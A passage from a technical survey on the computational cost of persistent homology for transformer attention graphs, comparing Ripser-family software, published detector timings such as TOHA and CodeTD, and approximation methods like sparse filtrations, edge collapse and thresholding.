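Testing whether an edge belongs to an apparent pair doesn't require information about other columns, so a GPU can test huge numbers of edges at once. Zhang, Xiao and Wang (2020), in *GPU-Accelerated Computation of Vietoris-Rips Persistence Barcodes*, built Ripser++ to use this parallelism. The GPU prepares and sorts the columns and finds the apparent pairs. The CPU reduces the few remaining columns and also computes H0.

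On an Nvidia V100, Ripser++ was between 5.5 and 31 times as fast as Ripser. For 1,000 points from the dragon data set, computed up to H2, the time fell from 49.0 to 5.8 seconds, with 8.8 GB of GPU memory and 3.8 GB of ordinary memory. For 1,088 points from an HIV data set, also up to H2, it fell from 147 to 7.1 seconds, with 11.4 GB of GPU memory and 6.7 GB of ordinary memory. The version of Ripser in this comparison did not yet skip apparent pairs. Bauer adopted that idea from Ripser++ in Ripser 1.2, so the speedup over the current program is probably smaller.

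GPU memory also limits the length of the text. Zhang and colleagues estimate memory at eight bytes per simplex of the dimension in question, which for H1 means eight bytes per edge. One head with 131,072 tokens would therefore need 69 GB, more than the V100's 32 GB.

The program giotto-ph runs on ordinary processors and also parallelises the reduction. It relies on Morozov and Nigmetov's result that threads may finish columns in any order, provided they only add earlier columns to later ones. According to Burella Pérez and colleagues, it is faster than Ripser++ with as few as 5 to 10 CPU cores. Their timings show that extra threads help on some inputs and not others. On the 4,096-point o3 set, computed up to H3 with distances up to 1.4, going from 8 threads to 48 cut the time from 6.9 to 2.6 seconds. On the dragon set, the only H1 benchmark in these timings, both runs took 1.3 seconds.

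Splitting a single reduction across cores is less useful for attention maps, because the 144 maps of BERT-base can already occupy 48 cores with one map each. It makes sense mainly when memory can hold only a few maps at a time.

### Processing fewer triangles

Another approach is to leave most triangles out of the complex from the start. *Computation of degree-1 persistent homology on larger point-clouds* (2023) introduces the reduced Vietoris–Rips filtration, which has the same H1 barcode as the full one but only on the order of n² triangles instead of n³. For 4,096 tokens, that means millions of triangles instead of billions. The proof covers every finite metric space, but the software finds the necessary triangles with a kd-tree, a search structure for points with coordinates, which tokens in an attention graph don't have. *The distilled Vietoris Rips filtration for persistent homology*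 (2024) develops the idea into an H1 algorithm that uses less memory and runs well in parallel.

*RedZeD* (Kapulkin and Kershaw, 2026), the newest program, needs no coordinates. It returns from cohomology to homology and tracks each edge's contribution to the loops that are still open. An edge is inactive once its contribution has dropped to zero. The program never generates a triangle with three inactive edges, because such a triangle cannot close a loop.

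The worked example in their paper has the same edge order as the four tokens here. When edge 1–3 arrives, the program generates triangles 1–3–4 and 1–2–3, which fill the ring and make all its edges inactive. When 2–4 arrives, triangle 2–3–4 alone makes that edge inactive too, so the program never generates 1–2–4. The saving grows with the number of points. With 400 points, about 10.5 million triangles have no effect on H1, and the program generated 296,911 of them in the worst case tested.

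Kapulkin and Kershaw compared Ripser with their program's version for Vietoris–Rips complexes in 22 tests on a laptop with 64 GB of memory. Their program was faster in 21 tests and used less memory in 16. In every H1 test, it was faster and used less memory. These are the developers' own measurements of a new program.

| Data set | Points | Dimension | Ripser | RedZeD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random points in a square | 12,000 | H1 | 50.7 s, 1,620 MiB | 4.6 s, 921 MiB |
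| Random points in 10 dimensions | 6,000 | H1 | 86.5 s, 4,400 MiB | 1.1 s, 258 MiB |
| o3 | 4,096 | H1 | 53.3 s, 8,360 MiB | 1.4 s, 177 MiB |
| Random distances | 450 | H1 | 251 s, 2,070 MiB | 0.4 s, 31 MiB |
| Random points in 10 dimensions | 1,800 | H2 | 92.7 s, 319 MiB | 45.4 s, 264 MiB |
| Random distances | 175 | H2 | 221 s, 2,080 MiB | 1.1 s, 69 MiB |

### The largest inputs

The largest input in these benchmarks with a complete H1 barcode, computed with no cut-off below the enclosing radius, is the 12,000-point set in the first row. The largest for H2 is the 6,040-point cyclo-octane set, which Ripser completed in the tests for *Unreduced Persistence Diagrams for Topological Machine Learning* (2025). Using 63 threads, the method in that paper was 59.5 times as fast as Ripser and used 454 times less memory. But it doesn't reduce the matrix, so its output is a substitute for the barcode,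 and a classifier would have to be trained on it separately.

Much larger inputs are possible if most pairs have no edge. *Dory* (Aggarwal and Periwal, 2021) reports a program that scales to millions of points and uses far less memory than earlier ones. The paper applies it to human genome data that record which stretches of DNA touch each other. A full table of distances between a million points would take two terabytes, so an input of this size has to be sparse.

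Ripser would run out of simplex indices when computing H2 for the longest contexts. It identifies each simplex by a signed 64-bit integer, which allows for 9.2 × 10^18 simplices, but one head with 131,072 tokens has 1.2 × 10^19 tetrahedra.

### What carries over to attention graphs

Ripser and its relatives compute correct barcodes for attention graphs. They need a symmetric table of distances, but Zhang and colleagues point out that the table need not satisfy the triangle inequality. Adding 1 to every distance between different tokens also turns an attention graph into a metric space, because these distances then lie between 1 and 2 and no direct path can be longer than a detour. The order of the edges is unchanged, and subtracting 1 afterwards recovers the original bar ends. Theorems about exact barcodes of finite metric spaces, such as the one behind the reduced filtration, therefore apply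 to attention graphs.

Ripser needed 251 seconds for 450 points with random distances, almost three times as long as for 6,000 points in ten-dimensional space. In H2, going from 158 to 175 points with random distances raised its time from 58 to 221 seconds. Random distances take longer because they need not satisfy the triangle inequality. When the inequality holds, two points that are both close to a third are also close to each other, so a triangle soon fills the gap. Without that guarantee, many more loops stay open for a while.

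Apparent pairs remain common even then. Zhang and colleagues filled distance tables with numbers in random order and found that 99.4% of the edges belonged to apparent pairs at 20,000 points. The remaining 0.6% amounts to 1.25 million edges. Subtracting the 19,999 edges of the spanning tree leaves about 1.2 million bars of nonzero length, or roughly 60 per point, compared with 0.3 per point for the dragon. A high percentage of apparent pairs is therefore a poor guide to how much work is left.

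None of these benchmarks includes an attention map. A trained head with a strong hub could be easier to compute than any point cloud in these tables. A head without a strong hub may more closely resemble the random distance matrices, since its distances can also violate the triangle inequality. If Kapulkin and Kershaw's results hold up, RedZeD is the safer choice for H1, because its advantage was greatest on the input that slowed Ripser most.

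### Rounding near 1

Attention graphs also pose a numerical problem that most point clouds do not. In a long text most attention weights a are tiny, so most distances 1 − a lie just below 1. Floating-point numbers in that range are widely spaced compared with the weights, so the computer rounds 1 − a to 1 if a is small enough. The limits below follow from the definitions of three common formats.

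| Format | 1 − a becomes 1 when a is at most | The average weight 1/n reaches this at |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.002 | 512 tokens |
| float16 | 0.00024 | 4,096 tokens |
| float32 | 0.00000003 | 33.5 million tokens |

Language models usually run in one of the two 16-bit formats. In bfloat16, weights of 0.001 and 0.0001 both give a distance of 1, although one link is ten times as strong as the other. The format can distinguish the weights themselves, because floating-point numbers are densely spaced near 0, so the difference is lost only when each weight is subtracted from 1.

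Ripser stores distances in float32, which only postpones the problem. With 131,072 tokens, the average attention weight a is about 0.0000076. For weights between zero and this average, float32 can represent only about 128 different values of the distance 1 − a, which billions of edges may have to share.

Tied distances don't necessarily slow the program down. Bauer's theorem about pairs of length zero doesn't apply when there are ties, so some columns may need additions and still yield no bar. But if all distances are equal, the share of edges in apparent pairs reaches its theoretical maximum of (n − 2)/n. So a run on badly rounded distances may finish quickly because little structure is left to find.

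The barcode is damaged less in H0 than in H1, because the spanning tree that determines H0 uses the strongest links available. A loop made of weak links can disappear from H1 altogether. In bfloat16, every loop that opens at a weight below 0.002 gets a bar of length zero, and these may be most of the loops in a text of many thousands of tokens.

The remedy is to sort the edges by a, from largest to smallest, rather than by 1 − a. If a program requires distances, 1/a works because it puts the edges in the same order and keeps nearly all the precision of the weights. A bar that ends at x under 1/a ends at 1 − 1/x under 1 − a. The model's software should also return the weights in float32, because two different weights can't be separated later if they have been rounded to the same 16-bit number.

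## Published running times on real attention maps

Benchmarks on point clouds and random distances give only a rough idea of how long it takes to compute barcodes from attention maps. Researchers who built detectors from barcodes and timed them provide better evidence, but they published few timings, and their models, hardware and text lengths differ. Their designs differ even more. At 512 tokens, one takes about 17 milliseconds per head and another takes more than half a second.

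### The first detectors

In 2021, Kushnareva and colleagues built a detector of machine-written text whose approach later work followed. They used texts of at most 128 tokens. For every BERT head, they combined counts at preset thresholds, summaries of the barcodes, and distances between the attention map and simple patterns, such as every token attending to the one before it.

Cherniavskii and colleagues used all three groups of features to judge grammaticality, and reported that barcode features took 70% of the computation time, threshold counts 24% and distances to patterns 6%. The threshold counts would take a larger share if the program did not stop its search for simple cycles early.

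The total was up to two hours on the English, Italian and Swedish data sets. The English set, CoLA, has 10,657 sentences, so two hours would mean 0.68 seconds per sentence. Computing the barcodes would take 0.47 seconds of this, or about 3 milliseconds for each of BERT's 144 heads. Even for single sentences, the barcodes took more time than the other features combined.

### Comparing two sentences

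Cherniavskii and colleagues also tested a task that needs no trained classifier. A program has to pick the grammatical sentence from a nearly identical pair, such as "Cheryl had trained Tara" and "Cheryl had murmured Tara". Their two scores are the mean H0 bar, computed for each sentence separately, and Representation Topology Divergence (RTD), which compares the two sentences' attention graphs directly.

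RTD looks for links that appear earlier in one graph than in the other. Let a_ij be the distance between tokens i and j in sentence A, and b_ij the distance between the corresponding tokens in sentence B. (These are distances, not attention weights.) The program builds a graph with two vertices for each token position, v_i and u_i, and these distances:

- v_i to v_j: 0
- v_i to u_i: 0
- u_i to u_j: b_ij
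- v_i to u_j: max(a_ij, b_ij)

Suppose tokens i and j are 0.65 apart in A and 0.47 apart in B. At distance 0, the path u_i–v_i–v_j–u_j exists. At 0.47, the edge between u_i and u_j closes the path into a ring. At 0.65, the ring's diagonals appear and triangles fill it. The H1 bar is therefore [0.47, 0.65], and its length is the difference between the two distances, 0.18. RTD is the sum of all such bar lengths.

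H0 cannot record this difference, because edges of length 0 connect all 2n vertices from the start, so every finite H0 bar has length zero. RTD therefore needs triangles, on a graph with two vertices per token. The result also depends on which sentence comes first, so the program computes RTD in both directions and compares the two values.

Cherniavskii and colleagues used Ripser++ with an Nvidia Tesla K80, a GPU with 12 GB of memory. For a 512-token text, the longest that BERT accepts, computing the mean H0 bar for all 144 heads took 2.41 seconds, and computing RTD took 94.5 seconds, about 39 times as long. That is 17 milliseconds per head for H0 and 656 for RTD. A faster GPU would probably not reduce the H0 time much, because Ripser++ computes H0 on the CPU.

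The gap was much smaller on the sentences the scores were meant to judge. The BLiMP benchmark contains 67,000 pairs of short sentences, and the whole set took 2.4 hours with the mean H0 bar and 15.7 hours with RTD. Both scores need two barcodes per head for each pair, so the times are comparable, and RTD took about 6.5 times as long. If the hours cover one model with 144 heads, a barcode took about 0.4 milliseconds for H0 and 2.9 for RTD. On sentences this short, fixed overhead such as starting the program and copying data can hide much of the difference between processing edges and processing triangles. Timings on short sentences therefore understate how much slower H1 is than H0 on longer texts.

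RTD also requires every token in one text to have a counterpart in the other, which matters more than its running time for most detectors. Cherniavskii and colleagues truncate the longer sentence when the token counts differ. This is tolerable for pairs that differ in a word or two, but the tokens of a prompt and its answer don't correspond in this way.

### Attaching an answer to its prompt

*Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* introduces TOHA, a hallucination detector for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model answers from documents that the system adds to its prompt. TOHA measures how loosely the answer is attached to the prompt in selected attention heads. Loose attachment suggests that the model made up part of the answer.

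The measure is called MTop-Div. To compute it, the program sets all distances between prompt tokens to zero, computes the H0 barcode of the resulting graph and adds up the lengths of the finite bars. The sum equals the length of a minimum spanning forest that attaches the response to the prompt, which follows from the link between H0 and spanning trees:

1. The finite H0 bars are the edge lengths of a minimum spanning tree.
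2. With p prompt tokens, Kruskal's algorithm can first join them with p − 1 edges of length zero. These contribute nothing to the sum.
3. The tree's other edges attach the response tokens, one edge for each token. A response token may link to the prompt directly or through other response tokens.
4. Removing the zero-length edges inside the prompt leaves a forest. Each of its trees contains exactly one prompt token, and the total length is MTop-Div.

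In the four-token example with tokens 1 and 2 as the prompt, the bars of 0.4 and 0.5 remain, so MTop-Div is 0.9. TOHA divides by the number of response tokens, so the score for this head is 0.45.

The score is also insensitive to small numerical errors. *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs* proves that if no distance changes by more than ε, MTop-Div changes by at most ε times the number of response tokens, so the divided score changes by at most ε. Rounding to bfloat16 can erase weak loops from H1, but it changes each distance, and therefore the divided score, by at most about 0.002.

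### Only the response rows matter

The definition of MTop-Div allows a program to do much less work when the prompt is long. It sets the distances between prompt tokens to zero, so the program never has to read the attention weights between them. Every other distance involves a response token, and the response comes after the prompt. Under a causal mask, the weight between two tokens is in the later token's row, so all the weights that MTop-Div depends on are in the response rows.

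With p prompt tokens and r response tokens, the number of weights needed is

r × p + r(r − 1)/2

For 100,000 prompt tokens and 500 response tokens, this gives about 50 million weights per head in the response rows, which fit in 200 MB at four bytes each. The whole graph has about 5 billion pairs, and Ripser would need 20 GB to store them at the same precision.

The prompt tokens are all at distance zero from one another, so the program can shrink the graph further by treating them as a single vertex. For each response token, it keeps only the strongest link to that vertex and the weights on earlier response tokens. This leaves 501 vertices and 125,250 edges, the same as for a 501-token text. Finding the forest then takes very little time, and most of the work is scanning the rows for the strongest links.

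These rows are also easy to obtain, because a model that generates text token by token computes one new row per head at each step. The program can process each row and discard most of it before the next arrives, so it never has to store the prompt's 100,000 × 100,000 map. TOHA's developers computed the divergence with Ripser.py, a Python version of Ripser, but a program that works only on the response rows would give the same score.

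The saving depends on how much of the text is prompt. The program must read a share of about 1 − (p/n)² of the pairs, where p is the number of prompt tokens and n is the total number of tokens.

| Prompt tokens | Response tokens | Weights needed per head | Share of all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 500 | 50 million | 1% |
| 50,000 | 50,000 | 3.75 billion | 75% |
| 500 | 100,000 | 5.05 billion | almost 100% |

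The saving is large for a question about a long document. It disappears when the response is very long, as when a model writes a large program from a short request. Treating the prompt as one vertex doesn't help in that case either, because nearly all the vertices belong to the response.

### Seven times or seventy times faster

TOHA also saves time by scoring each text with at most ten heads. Mistral-7B, one of the models in its tests, has 32 layers of 32 heads, so each text produces 1,024 maps. Choosing the heads requires computing MTop-Div for every head on a small set of labelled answers. With 100 answers, that is 102,400 computations, as many as TOHA later needs to score 10,240 texts at ten heads per text. A developer makes this choice once per model, and tests on other data sets suggest that the same heads often work there too.

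The published timing comes from *Hallucination Detection in LLMs with Topological Divergence on Attention Graphs*, which compares two hallucination detectors, TOHA and SelfCheckGPT, on 16 samples from the question-answering data set MS MARCO, using Mistral-7B on an Nvidia L40. SelfCheckGPT has the model answer the same question again and checks whether the answers agree. TOHA was about seven times as fast when SelfCheckGPT generated one additional answer. The paper shows the times in seconds only in a bar chart and omits the lengths of the 16 texts, so readers cannot work out the time per attention head.

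The claim that TOHA is more than 70 times as fast in practice is an inference from this measurement. SelfCheckGPT typically uses 10 to 20 additional answers, and seven times ten is 70. This assumes that ten answers take ten times as long as one, but a GPU can generate several answers to the same prompt in parallel, so the real factor may be well below 70.

Neither factor isolates the time spent on topology, since much of SelfCheckGPT's running time goes to generating text. The entropy-based detector in the same chart is a more useful comparison because it needs little more than the probabilities that the model assigns to its own tokens. TOHA's running time was close to that detector's, so for texts of this length, computing ten H0 barcodes adds little to the time needed to run the model.

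The same source describes computing MTop-Div for all layers and heads as highly expensive, and gives this as the reason for selecting a few.

### All heads, in both directions

CodeTD, a detector of faulty generated code by Voronkova and colleagues, requires more computation. It uses the same divergence, under the name MTD, but computes it for every head, in H0 and H1, and in both directions. In one direction the generated code attaches to the prompt, as in TOHA. In the other, the generated tokens are at distance zero from one another and the prompt attaches to them. Each head therefore has six features: four divergences and two averages of the tokens' attention to themselves, one for the prompt and one for the code. CodeLlama-7B has 1,024 heads, so the classifier receives 6,144 numbers for each program.

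The measured overhead is moderate. CodeLlama-7B took an average of 6.2 seconds to generate a solution to a HumanEval benchmark problem without CodeTD, and 11.5 seconds with it. The extra 5.3 seconds cover all layers and heads, which the software processes in parallel, and average about 5 milliseconds for each of the 1,024 heads. But this is elapsed time, and Voronkova and colleagues do not give the number of processors alongside it, so the actual computation per head could be many times larger.

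The appendix with these timings, "Computational Complexity", gives running times for only one model and one benchmark, and no formula for how they grow with text length. It also omits the average length of the texts. The limit was 512 tokens for prompt and solution together, and the memory figures suggest that most texts were much shorter. Voronkova and colleagues report an average of about 190 MB for HumanEval. They also estimate the storage needed for every attention map of the whole data set, at four bytes per weight. This works out at 141 to 243 MB per text, so the 190 MB is probably the size of the maps. With 1,024 maps, 190 MB corresponds to a text of about 215 tokens. The same calculation gives about 365 tokens for MBPP, another coding benchmark, where the average was 544 MB.

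A graph with 215 vertices has 1.6 million triangles, a graph for 512 tokens has 22.2 million, and the RTD graph of a 512-token text has 178 million. The difference in triangle count alone could explain much of the gap between CodeTD's 5 milliseconds per head and RTD's 656.

The overhead also looks smaller because generation is slow. A model runs once for each token it generates, but it can process a finished program in a single run. If CodeTD checked existing code, the same 5.3 seconds would be a much larger share of the total time.

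Voronkova and colleagues also report about 8 GPU hours for each combination of data set and model, on an Nvidia TITAN RTX, which is harder to reconcile with these timings. The HumanEval experiment had 4,100 generated solutions per model, and generating them takes 7 hours at 6.2 seconds each or 13 hours at 11.5 seconds each. The figures would agree if the barcodes ran mainly on the CPU and the GPU hours excluded barcode computation. The 8 hours may also be a rough average over data sets of different sizes.

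Storing the maps would have been impractical. They would fill 578 to 996 GB for all 4,100 solutions, depending on the model, and 1.0 to 1.7 TB for the 2,500 MBPP solutions. CodeTD therefore computes its features during generation and discards the maps. This limits the memory needed at any time, but anyone who wants a different feature later has to run the model again.

Voronkova and colleagues also applied CodeTD to CodeLlama-34B. This model has 48 layers of 64 heads, so it produces 3,072 maps per text, three times as many as the 7B model they timed.

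### What CodeTD loses on long prompts

Reading only the response rows saves work for just half of CodeTD's divergences. In the other half, the prompt attaches to the generated code, and each prompt token may attach through other prompt tokens, so the distances between prompt tokens matter. With 100,000 prompt tokens and 500 generated ones, the program can ignore only the 124,750 pairs inside the generated code.

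In the direction that TOHA uses, computing H1 also requires only the weights in the response rows, but it still requires triangles that join two prompt tokens to a generated token. Triangles inside the prompt can be left out because they only fill loops that are already filled at distance zero. About 2.5 trillion triangles per head remain in the 100,000-token example. A program like Ripser can avoid processing many of them, but it cannot replace the prompt with a single vertex as simply as for H0, because loops can leave the prompt at one token and return at another.

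### Updating the score during generation

A detector could save time by stopping a model as soon as its program starts to go wrong. Voronkova and colleagues propose a version of CodeTD that updates the H0 divergence every few tokens. They rely on union-find, the data structure that Kruskal's algorithm uses to track connected vertices. Union-find can add an edge in nearly constant time, so they conclude that the time for an update grows only in proportion to the number of new edges.

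However, union-find alone is not enough during generation. Kruskal's algorithm finds the shortest forest only if the edges arrive in order of distance, but here they arrive in order of the text, so a new token may bring edges shorter than those already in the forest.

Suppose two response tokens, A and B, each attach to the prompt at distance 0.9 and hardly attend to each other. The forest has length 1.8. A new token C attends to A and B with weight 0.45 each and to a prompt token with weight 0.1. Adding C to the existing forest by its shortest edge gives a length of 1.8 + 0.55 = 2.35. The minimum forest drops one old edge, links C to both A and B, and has length 0.55 + 0.55 + 0.9 = 2.0.

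Adding a token cannot make an edge necessary if the old forest did not need it, so the new forest consists of old forest edges and edges of the new token. If the prompt acts as one vertex, adding the r-th response token requires computing a spanning tree from at most 2r − 1 edges. For a response of 500 tokens, the last update involves 999 edges, which still takes very little computation.

H1 has no equally simple update. A new token can fill loops among earlier tokens and create others, so the program may have to change many pairs in the reduction.

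### Loops that pass from layer to layer

HalluZig needs far fewer barcodes than CodeTD because it produces only one per text. After averaging the heads and keeping the strongest 10% of the weights, Samaga and colleagues have one graph G_l for each layer l, all on the same tokens. They connect neighbouring layers through the union of their edges:

G_l → G_l ∪ G_(l+1) ← G_(l+1)

Going from G_l to its union with G_(l+1) adds the edges that are new in layer l+1, and going from the union to G_(l+1) removes the edges that layer l+1 lacks. Repeating this for all layers produces a zigzag of additions and deletions, and the H1 barcode records the layers in which each loop exists.

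Counting the loops in each layer is not enough to determine the zigzag barcode, as a small example shows. Let layer 1 contain the ring 1–2–3–4, with the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 1–4. Layer 2 lacks the edge 3–4 but has the edge 1–3. Each layer has four vertices, four edges and one component, so the formula for β1 gives one loop in both. The union has five edges and two loops. The ring ends when the edge 3–4 disappears, while the triangle 1–2–3 begins in the union and continues into layer 2. The barcode therefore has two bars. The triangle counts as a loop because HalluZig works with graphs and never fills triangles in.

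HalluZig's bars measure persistence across layers, not across distances as in the other pipelines, so its result depends on the 10% cut-off.

For 512 tokens, 10% of the pairs is about 13,000 edges per layer. A model with 32 layers, such as Llama-2-7B, then needs at most about 824,000 additions and deletions for the whole text, and fewer if neighbouring layers share edges. A list of the triangles for a single head on a text of the same length would have 22.2 million entries. But zigzag software does more work for each addition or deletion than a spanning tree algorithm does for each edge, so the number of changes does not directly give the running time. The models that Samaga and colleagues tested have between 3 and 13 billion parameters.

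### Heads as points

In all of these designs the vertices are tokens, so the graph grows with the text. Each head can also be treated as a single point. The distance between two heads then measures how much their attention maps differ, for instance as the square root of the summed squared differences between corresponding weights. Cherniavskii and colleagues use a scaled version of this distance to compare a head with a fixed pattern.

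The text length then affects only the computation of distances. A model with 1,024 heads has 523,776 pairs of heads. Under a causal mask, each head's attention map at 512 tokens has 131,328 weights, so computing all the distances takes about 69 billion elementary comparisons. The calculation is regular and suits a GPU. Doubling the text length increases the number of comparisons about fourfold.

The homology step always has 1,024 vertices and at most 178 million triangles, whether the text has 500 tokens or 100,000. The RTD graph for a 512-token text has the same number of vertices, and Ripser++ took about 0.66 seconds per head to process it on the K80. Distances between heads have a different structure, so this time indicates only the order of magnitude. The program computes just one such barcode per text, while RTD computes one per head.

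The head count becomes the limiting factor instead. Doubling it quadruples the size of the distance step and multiplies the number of triangles by eight. The program must also store the maps of earlier layers until it can compare them with later ones. At 512 tokens this takes about 540 MB in float32, and it grows with the square of the text length.

Such a barcode shows whether the heads fall into groups with similar attention, and whether these groups form loops. It contains no information about which tokens are attached to which, so its accuracy would have to be tested separately before it could replace MTop-Div or CodeTD's features.

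### The timings side by side

Almost every column changes from row to row, so the times below are not a ranking. Only the two rows for 512-token texts isolate the effect of the barcode at a known length. The CodeTD time is the difference between generation time with and without the detector. HalluZig is absent because the estimate above is in operations, not seconds.

| Method | Model | Maps per text | Tokens per text | Barcode | Software and hardware | Time |
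|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean H0 bar | BERT | 144 | 512 | H0 | Ripser++, Tesla K80 | 2.41 s per text |
| RTD | BERT | 144 | 512 | H1, on 1,024 vertices | Ripser++, Tesla K80 | 94.5 s |
| Mean H0 bar, all of BLiMP | BERT or RoBERTa, not specified | 144 | Short sentences | H0 | Ripser++, hardware not specified | 2.4 hours for 67,000 pairs |
| RTD, all of BLiMP | BERT or RoBERTa, not specified | 144 | Short sentences | H1, on twice as many vertices as tokens | Ripser++, hardware not specified | 15.7 hours for 67,000 pairs |
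| TOHA | Mistral-7B | At most 10 | Not reported | H0 | Ripser.py, L40 | Seconds only in a chart; about 7 times as fast as SelfCheckGPT with one extra answer |
| CodeTD | CodeLlama-7B | 1,024 | At most 512; average not reported | H0 and H1, both directions | TITAN RTX; number of processors not reported | 5.3 s per problem |

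## Approximations and the assumptions behind them

Researchers who reported both running times and text lengths used texts of at most 512 tokens. For texts hundreds of times longer, a detector could use an approximate barcode, provided the error has a known limit. Most approximation methods come from research on point clouds, and their guarantees depend on geometric conditions that attention graphs don't meet. Edge collapse, which is exact, and thresholding, which drops weak links, can also shrink the complex, and neither requires geometry.

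### Sparse Rips filtrations

Sheehy (2012), in *Linear-Size Approximations to the Vietoris-Rips Filtration*, showed how to approximate the barcode of n points with a complex whose size grows only in proportion to n. Cavanna, Jahanseir and Sheehy (2015), in *A Geometric Perspective on Sparse Filtrations*, gave a simpler version, in which the user chooses a number ε below 1 and the program does the following:

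1. It starts with any point and repeatedly picks the point farthest from those already picked. This distance is the new point's insertion radius, λ.
2. It grows a ball around every point at the same rate, and stops each ball at radius λ(1 + ε)/ε.
3. It removes a point once the common radius exceeds λ(1 + ε)²/ε. By then, the ball of some remaining point covers the removed point's ball.

Points in crowded regions have small insertion radii and disappear early, so few points remain when the long edges are added. The endpoints of each bar move by at most a factor of 1 + ε. A bar can be lost only if its end is at most 1 + ε times its start.

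The proof that one ball covers another uses the triangle inequality, which attention distances can violate. If token B attends to token A with weight 0.9, and token C attends to B with weight 0.8 but not to A, then B is close to both A and C, but A and C are at distance 1 from each other.

Adding 1 to every distance restores the triangle inequality, but it doesn't help here because the sparse complex is then the same as the full one. All distances lie between 1 and 2, so every insertion radius is at least 1, and the program removes no point before the common radius exceeds 4. Two balls meet when their common radius is half the distance between their centres, so every edge is already present by radius 1.

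Sheehy's size bound assumes a low doubling dimension d, where d is the smallest number such that 2^d balls of half the radius can cover any ball. For simplices up to dimension k, the bound is n times a factor of (1/ε)^O(kd). Sheehy also notes that a space of doubling dimension d has at most Δ^O(d) points, where Δ is the ratio of the longest distance to the shortest. In the shifted attention graph, Δ is at most 2, so d must grow at least in proportion to log n. The factor then grows as a power of n, so the bound is no longer linear in n.

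*Lower Bounds for Approximating the Vietoris-Rips Filtration* (McCabe, 2026) proves that for any fixed approximation factor, some family of metric spaces requires complexes that grow faster than linearly. For factors below √2, some spaces require exponential size. These exponential cases have only two distances, one twice the other, so they fit the 1-to-2 range of shifted attention distances. But each of their points is close to all but two of the others, and the row sums of an attention map rule out that many strong links. Moreover, the exponential growth comes from high-dimensional simplices, which are not needed to compute H1.

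Some methods work for arbitrary metric spaces, but with larger errors. McCabe lists one by Choudhary and colleagues, whose approximation factor grows with the number of points, and one by Leitão with a factor of 3 but no proven bound on size. A factor of 3 is useless for the shifted graph because no bar there ends at more than twice its start, so an empty H1 barcode would satisfy the guarantee. Even with a factor of 1.1, the barcode could omit every loop that opens at an attention weight below about 0.18.

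### Landmarks and random samples

A program can also compute the barcode of only a subset of the tokens, called landmarks, which are often chosen using the greedy order above. In a metric space, if every point lies within distance r of a landmark, the landmarks' barcode differs from the full barcode by at most 2r. In the shifted graph, r is at least 1 until every token is a landmark, so this error bound is at least 2, as large as the longest distance.

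Vin de Silva and Gunnar Carlsson's witness complex also uses the points that are not landmarks. Two landmarks receive an edge once a third point, called the witness, is close enough to both, and triangles fill in as in the Vietoris–Rips complex. With 512 landmarks and 131,072 tokens, the program needs about 67 million distances instead of 8.6 billion and produces at most 22.2 million triangles. The usual theorems about witness complexes assume that the points densely sample a smooth shape such as a curve or surface, and nobody has shown that tokens do. The edges also have a different meaning, because two landmarks may be linked when a third token attends to both, even if neither attends to the other. A classifier would have to be trained separately on these barcodes.

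Frédéric Chazal and colleagues proposed drawing many random subsets, computing a barcode for each and averaging a summary of the barcodes. This suits point clouds, where nearby points can replace one another and a few hundred may still outline the shape. Combining barcodes from different subsets is harder than averaging summaries. Sheehy writes that Chazal and Oudot had earlier computed barcodes for increasingly dense samples but could not merge them into one barcode with a guarantee.

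Tokens in an attention graph are poor substitutes for each other, because a strong link joins two particular tokens. A random sample of m of the n tokens has a probability of about (m/n)² of containing both ends of a given link. By the thresholding calculation, a head with 131,072 tokens has at most 2.6 million links of weight 0.05 or more. A random sample of 512 tokens would contain at most about 40 of these links on average. It would also miss any given hub token 99.6% of the time, although a program could always include the first token.

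### Edge collapse

Edge collapse removes edges without changing the barcode. Jean-Daniel Boissonnat and Siddharth Pritam developed it for Vietoris–Rips complexes. *Swap, Shift and Trim to Edge Collapse a Filtration* (Glisse and Pritam, 2022) gives a newer algorithm that works for any flag filtration, a sequence of complexes in which the graph alone determines every triangle and larger simplex. The algorithm uses distances only to order the edges, so the distances don't need to satisfy the triangle inequality.

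A vertex w dominates the edge u–v if w is linked to u, to v and to every common neighbour of the two. All triangles on the edge then fit together around w, so removing the edge neither opens nor closes a hole. *Additive Partial Matchings Induced by Persistence Maps* (2020) explains the basic rule for a filtration, which is that a program can delete the last edge without altering the barcode if some vertex dominates that edge. For an earlier edge, the program must also check the later steps of the filtration. It can postpone the edge for as long as some vertex dominates it, and delete the edge if that remains true to the end.

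In the four-token example, the last edge is 2–4. Tokens 2 and 4 share the neighbours 1 and 3, which are linked, so token 1 dominates the edge and the program deletes it. Tokens 1 and 3 share the neighbours 2 and 4, which are no longer linked, so no token dominates the previous edge, 1–3, and the program keeps it. It also keeps 1–4, whose ends had no shared neighbour when it arrived, and 1–2, 2–3 and 3–4, which join components. Two of the four triangles remain, and the loop's bar is still [0.7, 0.8].

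Edge collapse should shrink heads with a hub the most. In a head where every other token's strongest link is to the hub, the hub dominates every other edge, and only the n − 1 edges of the star survive. Edge collapse thus extends Ripser's enclosing-radius cut, which one weakly attached token can make ineffective. Under edge collapse, such a token can prevent the removal only of edges whose ends are both linked to it.

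The time the collapse takes can offset the saving. *A Simplified Algorithm for Identifying Abnormal Changes in Dynamic Networks* (2022) compared edge collapse with a method that, unlike edge collapse, does not guarantee an unchanged barcode. Edge collapse was faster on a 28-node network and slower on a 200-node network. Glisse and Pritam also describe parallel and approximate versions, but any version has to examine the edges. A full attention graph on 131,072 tokens has 8.6 billion edges per head, so edge collapse is more useful after another method has removed most of them.

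Edge collapse also applies only where triangles fill loops. In a bare graph, deleting an edge that closes a loop destroys that loop. HalluZig and the loop counts of Kushnareva and colleagues use bare graphs, so edge collapse would change their features.

### Thresholding: how many edges and triangles remain

Thresholding drops every link whose attention weight is below some value t. The bounds that follow are direct calculations from the definition of attention, not published theorems.

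As with the enclosing radius, the row sums limit the number of surviving edges. At most 1/t weights in a row can reach t, so the graph has at most

n/t

edges. To count triangles under a causal mask, take the latest of a triangle's three tokens. Its links to the other two are both in its own row, where at most 1/t links survive. The token can therefore be the latest member of at most C(1/t, 2) triangles, and the whole graph has at most

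n × C(1/t, 2)

triangles. Without a mask, attention can also run in a ring, from u to v to w and back to u, which adds at most n/(3t²) triangles.

For t = 0.05, each row keeps at most 20 links and each token is the latest member of at most 190 triangles. The table gives the limits for one head with 131,072 tokens.

| Threshold t | Edges, at most | Triangles, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 million | 5.9 million |
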